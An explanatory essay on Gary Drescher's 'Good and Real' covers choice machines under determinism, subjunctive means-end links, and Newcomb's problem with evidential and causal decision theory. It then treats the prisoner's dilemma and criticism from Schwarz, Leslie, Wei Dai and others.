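# Gary Drescher's Good and Real and subjunctive means-end reasoning

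## The book and its account of choice in a deterministic world

*Good and Real: Demystifying Paradoxes from Physics to Ethics* (MIT Press, 2006) is a book by the computer scientist Gary Drescher. Drescher starts from the view that the universe is a mechanism running by physical law, and asks what room that leaves for consciousness, choice, and right and wrong. He came to these questions from artificial intelligence. His earlier book, *Made-Up Minds*, describes a learning program that reproduces several early steps in the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how infants come to understand that objects persist. Penguin Random House's catalogue entry for *Good and Real* describes a pattern recurring across its topics, in which an objective account looks impossible until someone supplies a missing technical piece. For choice, the missing piece is an account of what it means to say that something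 *would be* the case if one acted in a certain way.

Drescher makes his argument about decisions in chapters 5 to 7 of *Good and Real*, which has eight chapters and 363 pages. Chapter 5 deals with choice under determinism, chapter 6 with Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes), and in chapter 7 he tries to derive part of ethics from the results. Chapters 2 to 4 prepare for this argument, and Tom Clark summarizes them in a 2006 review also titled *Good and Real*. Drescher holds that consciousness is what happens when a system that represents things starts to represent its own acts of representing, so a machine can be conscious. He holds that all events sit in a four-dimensional spacetime and that no moving "now" makes one of them more real than the rest. He also defends Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function never collapses and the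 universe, branches included, evolves deterministically. This matters to the argument because quantum chance might otherwise seem to remove the puzzle about choice. Drescher does not rely entirely on Everett's interpretation, however. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he claimed only that the universe is deterministic enough for his conclusions to apply.

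### The fruit and the cliff

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens at other times. Combined with the static picture of time, it makes deliberation seem odd. When someone wonders whether to take an umbrella, her taking it or leaving it already has its place in spacetime, and thinking can't change that. The fatalist concludes that there is no point in doing anything in particular.

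Drescher's answer, as he set it out in the 2009 talk, begins with a simulation. Imagine a program that generates a virtual world with somewhat intelligent creatures in it. The program specifies the starting conditions and the rule for calculating every later state, so it leaves nothing open. One creature has some tasty fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. Its program takes it through roughly these steps:

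1. It considers the moves it could make, right and left.
2. For each move it works out what would be the case if it made that move. If it went right, it would get the fruit. If it went left, it would fall.
3. It ranks the results by its preferences, which give the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one.
4. It makes the move with the better result, and goes right.

Drescher calls a mechanism of this kind a choice machine, and he thinks people are choice machines too. On his account, choosing consists only of these steps. The choice is a computation, and a computation takes place whether or not its result was in doubt. A calculator really adds a list of numbers, even though only one answer is correct. Drescher makes the comparison with a motor, arguing that someone who says an agent made no real choice because the outcome was predetermined might as well say that a motor exerted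 no real force for the same reason. "Both choice making and motor spinning are particular kinds of mechanical processes," he writes on page 192, in a passage that Clark quotes.

On the separate question of whether the choice is worth making, Drescher's slogan, also the subtitle of chapter 5, is that inalterability does not imply futility. An outcome is inalterable, in his sense, if it never changes from what it was always going to be. An action is futile if the outcome would be the same whatever one did. The creature's meal is inalterable, like everything else in its world, but going right is not futile, because if the creature went left it would get no meal. If its feet were glued to the ground, its deliberation would be futile, but determinism would not be the reason. The creature never falls, because it considered falling and ranked it low. Its deliberation is itself an event in spacetime,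 and the outcome depends on it.

Drescher adds that an agent that correctly anticipates what would follow from each action will reach its goals more often than one that acts at random, or one that has reasoned its way into fatalism and does nothing in particular. An engineer who wanted agents to succeed would therefore build choice machines, and natural selection in a large enough virtual world would tend to produce them.

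A fatalist can still object that the laws also fix whether she deliberates. That is true, but it gives her no reason to stop. She would probably do worse if she stopped, and the creature went to the right because of the same sort of fact.

Drescher shares these ideas with the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) also splits the deciding mechanism into a part that computes possible actions and their consequences and a part that decides among them. McCarthy also says the process feels free because the mechanism, though deterministic, generates its options using a theory in which several actions are open. Drescher differs in how broadly he goes on to interpret the phrase "what would be the case".

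Some readers who like Drescher's conclusions still find his notion of choice underdeveloped. In a 2009 review titled *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor, the reviewer complains that Drescher often seems to fall back on a folk-psychological idea of choosing. The reviewer wanted a concept that separates when a person chooses from when she notices, by introspection, that the choice is irrevocable. This distinction hardly matters for the creature at the cliff, but it matters much more when someone else can predict the choice before the chooser is aware of having made it.

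### Does "inalterable" mean "necessary"?

A commenter under the transcript of the talk accused Drescher of a modal scope fallacy, that is, of attaching the word "must" to the wrong part of a sentence. Write *L* for the laws of nature, *E* for some earlier state of the universe and *A* for the agent's action. Determinism gives

□((*L* ∧ *E*) → *A*),

where □ means "necessarily": it must be that, given these laws and this past, the agent does *A*. It does not give □*A*, that the agent must do *A*. In the same way, every wife must be married, but it does not follow that any particular wife had to marry. The commenter concluded that the creature's move is not inalterable at all, since it depends on the creature's choice.

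This is logically correct, but it is less clear that Drescher makes the mistake. When he explains inalterability, he says only that no event ever changes from what the starting conditions determined, which is weaker than saying that the event is necessary. His argument also doesn't need the disputed step, because he grants the fatalist that everything is inalterable and denies that futility follows. If the commenter is right, the fatalist's premise fails as well as her inference, and Drescher's conclusion stands. The commenter also thought the main argument survives.

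A more careful opponent can avoid the fallacy altogether. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen did so in his consequence argument, which aims to show that free will and determinism are incompatible. He introduced an operator N, where N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about it. Two rules govern it. The first allows a step from □*p* to N*p*: nobody has a choice about what is necessary. The second allows a step from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*) to N*q*: if nobody has a choice about *p*, or about *p*'s leading to *q*, nobody has a choice about *q*. Now let *E* be the state of the world long before anyone was born. The argument runs:

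1. □(*E* → (*L* → *A*)), which is determinism, rearranged.
2. N(*E* → (*L* → *A*)), from 1 by the first rule.
3. N*E*, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
4. N(*L* → *A*), from 2 and 3 by the second rule.
5. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. N*A*, from 4 and 5 by the second rule.

This argument doesn't rely on a confusion about the scope of "must". Many compatibilists respond by attacking the second rule, but Drescher can give a stranger reply and reject line 3. In the talk he maintained that people have a choice about some things that their actions can neither change nor cause, including certain facts about the distant past. Most people will think this creates a worse problem than it solves. Whether it does depends on what it means to have a choice about something. For Drescher, an agent has a choice about anything that *would be* different if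 the agent acted differently and that figures in its choosing.

### Two ways of reading "what would be the case if"

The phrase is easy to apply to the fruit and the cliff. We suppose the move, run the physics forward and look at the result. But the creature's world is deterministic, so its laws and starting state together entail that the creature goes right. Supposing that it goes left contradicts them, so some part of this picture has to change. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023) presents the difficulty as two conditionals that both seem true: had you chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature, and had you chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. If the laws are deterministic, standard theories have to reject at least one of these, but Gallow offers a theory that keeps both.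 The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the theory in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced by it.

Drescher calls this relation the "would be-if" relation, or the subjunctive or counterfactual relation. In 2009 he said that the formal treatments by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl are not necessarily the right ones for making choices. Pearl's method shows why he might think so. It works out what would happen if a variable had a certain value by setting the variable to that value from outside and cutting its links to its own causes. Drescher has objected that this is a model of free will and not of mechanical choice. A choice machine's action has causes, and the machine may know something about them.

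Decision theorists have two main ways of turning "what would be the case if I did this" into a rule for choosing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the action that would be the best news, the one with the highest expected value given that one takes it. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*, that value is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is how much the agent values it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the action whose causal effects are expected to be best. In a common version, the agent lists the possible states *k* of everything that its action has no influence on, and calculates

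U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) · U(*a*, *k*),

where U(*a*, *k*) is the value of doing *a* in state *k*. The probabilities of the states stay the same whichever action the agent has in mind. That is the whole difference from EDT, where supposing an action can shift the probability of things the action does not affect.

The creature at the cliff goes right under either rule. The two rules give different answers when an action is a *sign* of something it doesn't cause. Suppose a certain gene inclines people to enter a seminary and also kills most of its carriers before they are 40. For a woman who wants a long life, learning that she will enter the seminary is bad news, and a simple application of EDT counts this against going. Under CDT it doesn't count, because she already has the gene or doesn't. Most people side with CDT here, though its supporters disagree about the details. Schwarz, for example, in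 *Why would you do that?*, is generally happy with CDT but worries about exactly how to formulate it.

Drescher doesn't fit entirely into either camp. In the 2009 talk he said that the book sketches what one could see as "a modified evidentialist theory", and the Bayesian Investor review places his subjunctive relation somewhere between causation and correlation.

### Crossing the street

Clark reports that the less familiar half of Drescher's answer begins with the "seemingly innocent example of safely crossing the street". Drescher then turns to Newcomb's problem and claims that an action's link to a goal can be a reason to act even if the action doesn't cause the goal. The street example poses a hidden problem for anyone who wants to accept such links.

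A careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is safe, and she knows this about herself. She is at the kerb and has not looked yet. Suppose the road is clear 30% of the time, and she values a safe crossing at 10, waiting at 0 and getting hit at −1,000. The road has been safe every time she has crossed. If she estimates from that record, the probability that the road is safe given that she crosses is 1, so V(cross) = 10. This is higher than the value of waiting, so she steps out without looking. In the causal calculation, her crossing has no influence on the traffic, so U(cross) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−1,000) = −697, and she should wait and look.

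She should not conclude that crossing would make the road safe. Her record was good because she looked first, and the argument could lead her to skip looking. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a similar mistake in general terms, in which an agent judges a choice good merely because it was right in the circumstances where the agent can imagine making it.

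A defender of EDT can reasonably reply to this version that the pedestrian should use all her evidence, including her knowledge that she hasn't looked this time. About 30% of crossings made without looking are safe, so the evidential calculation also gives −697.

The reply works less well for an agent that is *certain* it crosses only when the road is safe, and that can see a truck coming. Such an agent can deduce that it will not cross. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true, so the agent can then prove "if I cross, the road is safe", and even "if I cross, I become rich". The conditional probabilities in the evidential formula don't help either, because the usual definition divides by the probability that the agent crosses, which is now zero. Likewise, once the creature at the cliff has proved that it will go right, it can prove that going left leads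 to any amount of fruit.

This matters for a proposal that Drescher made after the book, which Eliezer Yudkowsky restates in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. The agent knows some facts about the universe and itself, and has an inference system for deriving more. It also has a preference scheme that assigns values to sets of facts, and it selects an action that *implies* a most-preferred set. If "implies" means only "allows one to deduce", the agent can end up under the truck.

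CDT solves this problem by holding fixed everything that the action does not cause. The pedestrian therefore treats the traffic as fixed and waits. Drescher can't accept this solution as it stands, because it would remove every non-causal link, including the ones he wants to defend. He needs a relation under which crossing the street is no reason to expect a safe road, but some other actions are reasons to expect a particular past. Causation can't distinguish these cases, because the action doesn't cause the desired fact in either.

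## Newcomb's problem and acting for what one cannot cause

Raising a hand is Drescher's simplest example of an action that gives someone a reason to believe the past was a certain way. In the 2009 talk he assumed a deterministic universe and defined a property P of its total state at a moment. A state has P if and only if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants the state a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his right hand, and if he would rather it had lacked P, he need only keep that hand down.

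He doesn't change the past by raising his hand, nor does he cause it, on the usual understanding that causes come before their effects. But he can't reasonably raise his hand and expect the ancient state to have lacked P. Drescher concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. Someone who cared about P but kept her hand down because nobody can change the past would repeat the fatalist's mistake and give up something she could have had.

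The example can look like a trick, since in a deterministic universe "the past state had P" means little more than "my hand is up". A follower of David Lewis can also resist it. On Lewis's treatment of counterfactuals, if a person whose hand is down had raised it, a small violation of our laws would have occurred shortly before the hand went up. The distant past would have been just as it was, so the ancient state would still have lacked P. The example therefore shows what follows if one holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary with the action, as Drescher does, but it doesn't prove that anyone has a choice about the past.

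Drescher calls this relation a subjunctive means-end link. An action has such a link to a goal when the goal would hold if the agent took the action. The link gives her a reason to take the action, whether or not it causes the goal. When the creature goes right to get the fruit, the link is also causal. The link between the hand and P is acausal, meaning that the action doesn't bring the goal about. A mere correlation gives no reason to act. The careful pedestrian's crossings are correlated with safe roads, but if she stepped out without looking, the road would be no safer.

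Drescher didn't put it this way in the talk, but one plausible reason the hand counts and the crossing doesn't is that the hand matches P however the agent comes to raise it, even if she raises it *for the sake of* P. The pedestrian's good record depends on her looking first, so it would no longer hold once she crossed for the sake of the record.

### The two boxes

Nobody is likely to care about P itself, but Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, makes a large sum of money depend on a past fact of the same sort. In Drescher's telling, a mischievous benefactor offers someone two boxes, a small transparent one that contains $1,000 and a large opaque one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the large box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A few minutes ago, the benefactor took a very detailed snapshot of the local state of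 the universe and simulated it faster than real time to predict her choice. He put the million in the large box if and only if the simulation showed her taking only that box. The contents are now settled, and she knows all of this.

Drescher admits that such prediction is physically implausible, but he thinks it is logically possible as long as the simulator doesn't have to simulate itself. The large box's opaque walls help avoid this. If the chooser could see inside, she would in effect know the result of the simulation, so the simulator would have to predict its own output to predict her choice.

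Drescher then reasons as he did with the hand. She takes just the large box if and only if the universe, at the time of the snapshot, was in a state that leads by physical law to her doing so. The benefactor put the million in if and only if the universe was in such a state. So if she one-boxed, the million would be there, and she should one-box for the sake of the million.

A perfect predictor isn't necessary. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes. The expected values, given each choice, are

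V(one box) = *p* × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000*p* is more than 1,001,000, or when the predictor's accuracy *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

The causal decision theorist thinks that these are the wrong figures to compare. Her own case starts from the four possible payoffs:

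| | Million in the large box | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The benefactor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now affects which column she is in. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If *q* is her probability that the million is there, then one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so she doesn't need to know *q* to see that two-boxing is worth more. A friend who could see inside the large box would also hope that the agent takes both, whatever was in it. It would be odd for the agent to ignore advice that she knows a well-informed friend would give her.

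Both arguments have always had followers. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem, 89 favoured taking the large box alone, 37 favoured taking both, and 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. The case for two-boxing does not depend entirely on the table. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the principle that an option that does better in every causally independent state is the rational one, and give counterexamples to it. They still favour taking both boxes, because they hold that rational choice aims at the most *actual* value.

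Drescher's main reply is that people who follow the causal reasoning can expect to go home with $1,000. They complain that the benefactor rigged the situation against rational people, like an examiner who gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher finds this complaint highly suspect, because the examinee doesn't know about the rigging, while the agent in Newcomb's problem does and can take it into account when she chooses.

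This reply is weaker than it looks. An examinee who learned of the rigging could write wrong answers, and those answers would *cause* her to get points. The two-boxer objects that nothing she can do at this stage would cause a million to appear. Saying that she can still "take it into account" assumes that acausal links count, which she denies. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) summarizes a related point from James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, who argues that, given whatever is in the box, the causal theorist makes the best of her situation and the one-boxer doesn't.

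Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the complaint that causal theorists end up poorer has not settled the debate, and they look for a case in which a causal theorist loses money by choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore holds $3 with probability 0.25, and he loses 25 cents on average. But he can't influence yesterday's prediction, and he knows that at least one box contains $3, so he must give at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more of containing it. By the causal calculation that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it.

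In a second version, the seller approaches him the day before and offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He foresees that he will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He has now lost money for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

This is a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could always have walked away. A defender of CDT might answer that the buyer could make himself unpredictable, say by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a deterministic program whose code the seller has read can't do this, and they add variants in which the seller penalizes randomizing. Their cases favour Drescher over CDT but not over EDT, since a buyer who follows EDT also keeps his money.

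### With the million in view

Drescher disagrees with ordinary EDT when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor simulates the agent seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. The real agent finds the million there if the simulated agent takes only that box, and finds the box empty if the simulated agent takes both.

Drescher's rule concerns only what the agent would do on seeing the million. That has a definite answer even for a contrary agent who takes both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. If the rule were merely "fill the box if she will one-box", no prediction about her could come true. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses essentially Drescher's rule, with the million there only if the predictor expected the agent to one-box "upon seeing it".

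Now suppose she sees the million, which won't vanish if she takes both boxes. Drescher holds that she should still take only the large box and leave the $1,000, by the same two-step argument as before. If she took both, the state of the universe at the time of the snapshot would have been one that leads to her taking both on seeing a million. The predictor would have found this out, and the box would be empty. She knows the box isn't empty, but the conditional is about what *would* be so if she took both. Drescher himself calls this advice "shockingly counter-intuitive" and doesn't expect a short talk to settle the matter.

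An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and uses everything she has seen will disagree with Drescher about leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is even slightly fallible, she can calculate that, given the million she sees, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected value only if she evaluates the choice before she looks. With a 99% accurate predictor, a person who would one-box on seeing the million, and take the $1,000 on finding the large box empty, can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A person who would take both boxes in either case can expect 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

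Drescher appeals to this difference when he says that those who accept his advice do better than those who reject it, who would never see the million. Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this kind of argument in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He is criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose later theory also favours one-boxing with transparent boxes, but most of what he says applies to Drescher too. For Schwarz, two-boxing is plainly rational here because it guarantees $1,000 more. Whether one-boxers "fare better" depends on how they are compared with two-boxers. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave richer, and the same is true among people who see an empty one. One-boxers do better only if the comparison also takes into account how likely each group is to see a full box.

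Schwarz agrees that this wider comparison can make sense. It is roughly the one an engineer would make when deciding what sort of agent to build. But the engineer's answer depends on the environment. If someone punished agents for using a certain decision theory, it would be wise not to build agents that use it, but this wouldn't make the theory wrong. That seems right, although Drescher can point out that his predictor considers only what the agent would do, whatever her theory. An agent who one-boxed out of superstition would get the million just as surely.

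Schwarz also has a more fundamental objection. Suppose the large box is empty and the predictor is fallible. By the normal rules of English, he says, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, there is also a "backtracking" reading, which reasons back from the supposed act to its likely causes, and on which you would get a million. But the ordinary reading remains, and facts about who gets rich in the long run can't show that the claim is false on that reading.

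Drescher has a partial answer to this, since he was asking which "would be-if" relation an agent ought to use for making choices and never claimed to be analysing English. But he then needs another reason to favour the backtracking reading. He mostly argues that the alternative leaves people lamenting their rationality, and Schwarz doesn't think that this is a reason.

Under the rule above, nothing depends on what the agent does when the large box is empty, so if she finds it empty she may as well take the $1,000. In the dual-simulation version of the problem in section 6.3 of *Good and Real*, however, Drescher would forgo the $1,000 even if he could see that the large box was empty, which many one-boxers would not do.

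One could defend that by imagining a predictor who runs two simulations, one in which the agent sees the million and one in which she sees an empty box. The predictor fills the real box only if she leaves the $1,000 in both. Now she sees that the real box is empty. If she were to leave the $1,000, the simulated agent facing an empty box would have left it too. The real box would then have been full, provided that she would also leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. So she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

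If the predictor is infallible, only simulated agents with this disposition ever face the empty box. If he is right 99% of the time, about one such agent in a hundred leaves with nothing, and the group averages $990,000. People who leave the $1,000 beside a full box but take it beside an empty one average $10,990.

Leaving the $1,000 is harder to accept when the agent sees that the large box is empty than when she sees a million in it. With the million there, she at least acts for the sake of something she has, but here she can see that she doesn't have the million that would have been hers. Drescher's original case for choice machines was that they reach their goals more often than fatalists do, and this agent can see that she won't reach hers. The argument for leaving the $1,000 has to be about how well her way of choosing does across both situations. The later problem of counterfactual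 mugging raises the same issue more directly.

### Causation, correlation or something in between

In his 2009 review on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey agrees with Drescher about one-boxing but not about the reason for it. He can't see what the subjunctive relation is supposed to be. It behaves much like causation, and he sees no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it is causation. He thinks the one-box choice causes the money to be in the box, and that Drescher resists this because Drescher is unclear about when a choice takes place.

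McCluskey finds Drescher clearer on Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone gets a large sum today for sincerely intending to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. By the time she is due to drink it, she has either received the money or not. McCluskey thinks Drescher almost reaches a better answer to this puzzle than subjunctive relations, but then backs away from it.

If the agent really makes the choice before the snapshot and only notices it later, the choice can cause the prediction in the ordinary way. This solves Newcomb's problem neatly, but it doesn't help with the raised hand, because nobody was making choices a billion years ago. McCluskey would have to say either that causation runs backwards there or that the agent has no choice about P. Others have been willing to talk of backward causation, at least in Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026)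 cites an argument by Schmidt (1998) that a case with a highly accurate predictor is best viewed as backward causation, even though Schmidt's scenario contains none in the ordinary sense.

The difference between the hand and the street crossing begins to answer the objection that the link is only a correlation. A correlation that would survive the agent's acting on it is more useful to her than one that wouldn't. But this only shows which correlations to rely on, and doesn't establish that there is a further relation behind them.

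An agent can also have reason to one-box without any acausal link. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), argues that someone could base her choice on anything, such as the number of letters in a childhood friend's name, so a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of her. While she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the benefactor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives this a probability of 1% and cares how much the original gets. One-boxing then gains an expected $10,000 by ordinary causation, at a cost of less than $1,000.

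This works even when the boxes are transparent, because the simulated agent also sees a million. But the simulation must have a point of view that she might be occupying, and a cruder predictor's model of her would not have one. Like McCluskey's solution, it does not help with the case of the hand.

The idea closest to Drescher's predates his book. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines a deterministic universe whose two halves mirror each other exactly. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He doesn't cause the second throw, but he can ensure that it happens, rather than merely gain evidence that it does. He calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it is as good as causation for getting things done.

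In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor, Professor Laplace, has a computer replica of the chooser that makes the choice before the chooser does. Opening the transparent box would quasi-cause the replica to have opened its replica box earlier, and the professor, seeing the replica do so, would have left the large box empty. The chooser's act is therefore linked acausally to the replica's earlier act, which causally affects whether the large box contains money.

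Leslie also has a good reply to the table of payoffs. Suppose an actor tries to copy which of two buttons you press but sometimes makes mistakes, and you get far more if you both press the less tempting button than if you both press the tempting one. The same kind of table would show that the tempting button gives you more whatever the actor does, but it would be foolish to choose on that basis, because what he does depends on you. The table therefore proves nothing unless its columns are independent of your choice. The causal theorist will say that causal independence is enough. Leslie says that quasi-causal independence matters too, and that quasi-causation comes in degrees. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Leslie would take only one, which has an expected value of $600,000 by the evidential calculation, against $401,000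 for taking both.

Leslie and Drescher disagree about how far back such links can reach. Leslie holds that one can quasi-cause behaviour whose causes are similar to those of one's own, but not the causes themselves. If a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop a disease, a smoker may quasi-cause her twin to smoke, but she doesn't quasi-cause either of them to have the gene. This restriction is sensible and avoids the standard objection to EDT. It also excludes the raised-hand example, because P involves no replica and is a fact about the very conditions that lead to the action.

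Drescher therefore can't borrow the restriction, and it isn't obvious what he should replace it with. Suppose the gene that inclines people to enter a seminary and shortens their lives settles the decision completely. If it works by overriding the woman's deliberation, her deliberation is futile, as it would be for the creature with its feet glued to the ground. But it might work *through* her deliberation, by shaping which reasons move her. Then she would lack the gene if she stayed out of the seminary, just as the ancient state would have lacked P if the hand had stayed down. By the same reasoning, she should stay out to live longer.

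Some people will accept that conclusion, and others will think it refutes the raised-hand argument. Drescher conceded in 2009 that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation, which he had not presented. His examples showed the results he thought such a theory would have to produce. The book's "modified evidentialist" sketch would have to depart from evidentialism far enough that she leaves $1,000 beside a visible million, and it would also have to settle whether she has a choice about her genes.

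## From the prisoner's dilemma to ethics

Nobody will ever meet Drescher's benefactor, so an argument that depended on near-perfect prediction would matter little to how people should live. Drescher's next case needs no simulator, and he drops the assumption of determinism as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each write down "cooperate" or "defect". Drescher used these payoffs in the 2009 talk, with the row player's money first:

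| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $99, $99 | $0, $100 |
| Defect | $100, $0 | $1, $1 |

Each player cares only about her own money, and they play only once. Both are able to find the correct answer, by which Drescher means the one that maximizes a player's own expected payoff. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $100 instead of $99, and if he defects, it pays $1 instead of nothing. Under standard game theory, each player should therefore defect, but if both do, they get $1 each instead of the $99 each they could have had by cooperating.

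Newcomb's problem has much the same structure. With Drescher's figures, a player gets $1 if she defects and $99 if the other player cooperates, and the two amounts add up. The $1 corresponds to the small box, and the other player's cooperation fills the large one. David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called the dilemma "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem at all. Lewis thought the rational prisoner betrays the other, whereas Drescher draws the opposite conclusion from the same likeness.

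### Two people solving the same problem

Drescher's argument assumes that both players get the answer right. If one player were to cooperate, cooperating would be the correct choice, so the other would cooperate too. If she were to defect, he would defect. She is therefore choosing between $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and she should cooperate for the sake of his cooperation, even though she does nothing to cause it. Drescher compares this to predicting a competent person's answer to an addition problem, which anyone who can add can do by working out the sum.

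The comparison also suggests an objection to Drescher. If a competent adder wrote that 2 + 2 = 5, we would conclude that this adder had made a mistake, not that every other competent adder would write 5 too. A causal theorist believes that defecting is the correct answer, so she'll say that a player who cooperates has also made a mistake, and that the other player will take the $100. She holds the correct answer fixed and gives up the assumption that the player is competent, whereas Drescher keeps that assumption and lets the correct answer vary.

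Drescher could reply that the player hasn't worked out the answer yet, and that here, unlike in arithmetic, the answer depends on what the other player does. She can therefore consider both possible answers. If defecting is correct, they get $1 each, and if cooperating is correct, they get $99 each. This reply is fair, but it leaves a difficulty. Once she concludes that cooperating is correct, she can predict that the other player will cooperate, and then defecting looks worth $100. She is now in the same position as someone who sees the million in the transparent box, and she will cooperate only if she accepts Drescher's unpopular advice about that case.

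Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the reasoning even for identical players. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines the police arresting a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both confess, they get five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing is better for Twinky whatever her clone does. Schwarz therefore says that rational twins will spend five years in prison, though irrational twins who stayed silent would serve only one.

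### How similar do the players have to be?

Most players are neither clones nor perfect reasoners. Suppose the other player's choice matches hers with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. Then

V(cooperate) = 99*p*

V(defect) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 100 = 100 − 99*p*.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 100/198, or about 50.5%. At 60%, it is worth $59.40, against $40.60 for defecting.

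The threshold is this low because defecting is worth so little under Drescher's payoffs. Defecting is worth more in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, where players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. With those payoffs, *p* has to be above 5/6, or about 83%, and for Twinky it has to be above 71%.

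A causalist accepts the arithmetic but denies that *p* should guide the choice. As in Newcomb's problem, the causalist uses the same probability that the other player cooperates when evaluating both options, because neither option affects what he does. Defecting then comes out $1 ahead. A player's own cooperation would be evidence that the other player cooperates, but it wouldn't cause him to do so.

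A correlation above 50.5% isn't enough for Drescher either, because the careful pedestrian's crossings were perfectly correlated with safe roads. He needs the players' choices to match even when one of them cooperates for the sake of that match. This is plausible if both players follow the same reasoning, even if they differ in other ways. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* says it is much easier to find a creature that would make your choice in one limited problem than one that would also draw the same picture as you.

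Ordinary people may not be alike even to that extent. Drescher said in the talk that he would like to show that enough of the "would be-if" relation still holds among people of limited rationality, perhaps in a weaker form, to justify cooperating. He knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment and called the question open. Leslie's idea that quasi-causation comes in degrees doesn't establish how strong the link between two strangers is.

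### A player who wants the match to fail

The cryptographer Wei Dai thinks chapter 7 of *Good and Real* has a fatal flaw, because Drescher overlooks a difference in incentives between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Newcomb's benefactor gains nothing from a wrong prediction, but each player in the dilemma would gain if she defected and the other didn't. Each player therefore has a motive to look for a line of thought that leads her to defect and that hasn't occurred to the other. Dai had pointed out this difference in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 April 2009.

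Drescher rules out such cleverness by stipulating that both players find the one correct answer, but nothing rules it out in real life. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ. He suggested that deciding to search for a way to defect might count as defecting, or as defecting with some probability. If so, a player who starts searching should expect the other to be searching too. Yudkowsky also thought that a player might get away with defecting alone if her reasons were unusual enough.

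Even without any such search, Drescher's followers fare differently in the two problems. Wei Dai (2009) describes an agent that is equally likely to play against its own kind or a follower of CDT. The agent follows timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's theory that one should choose as if setting the output of the abstract computation one carries out. With Drescher's payoffs, the TDT agent expects 0.5 × 99 = $49.50 from cooperating, because other TDT agents will cooperate and CDT agents won't. It expects only $1 from defecting, because then everyone defects, so it cooperates. The CDT agents average $50.50, because they get $100 against half of their opponents and $1 against the rest.

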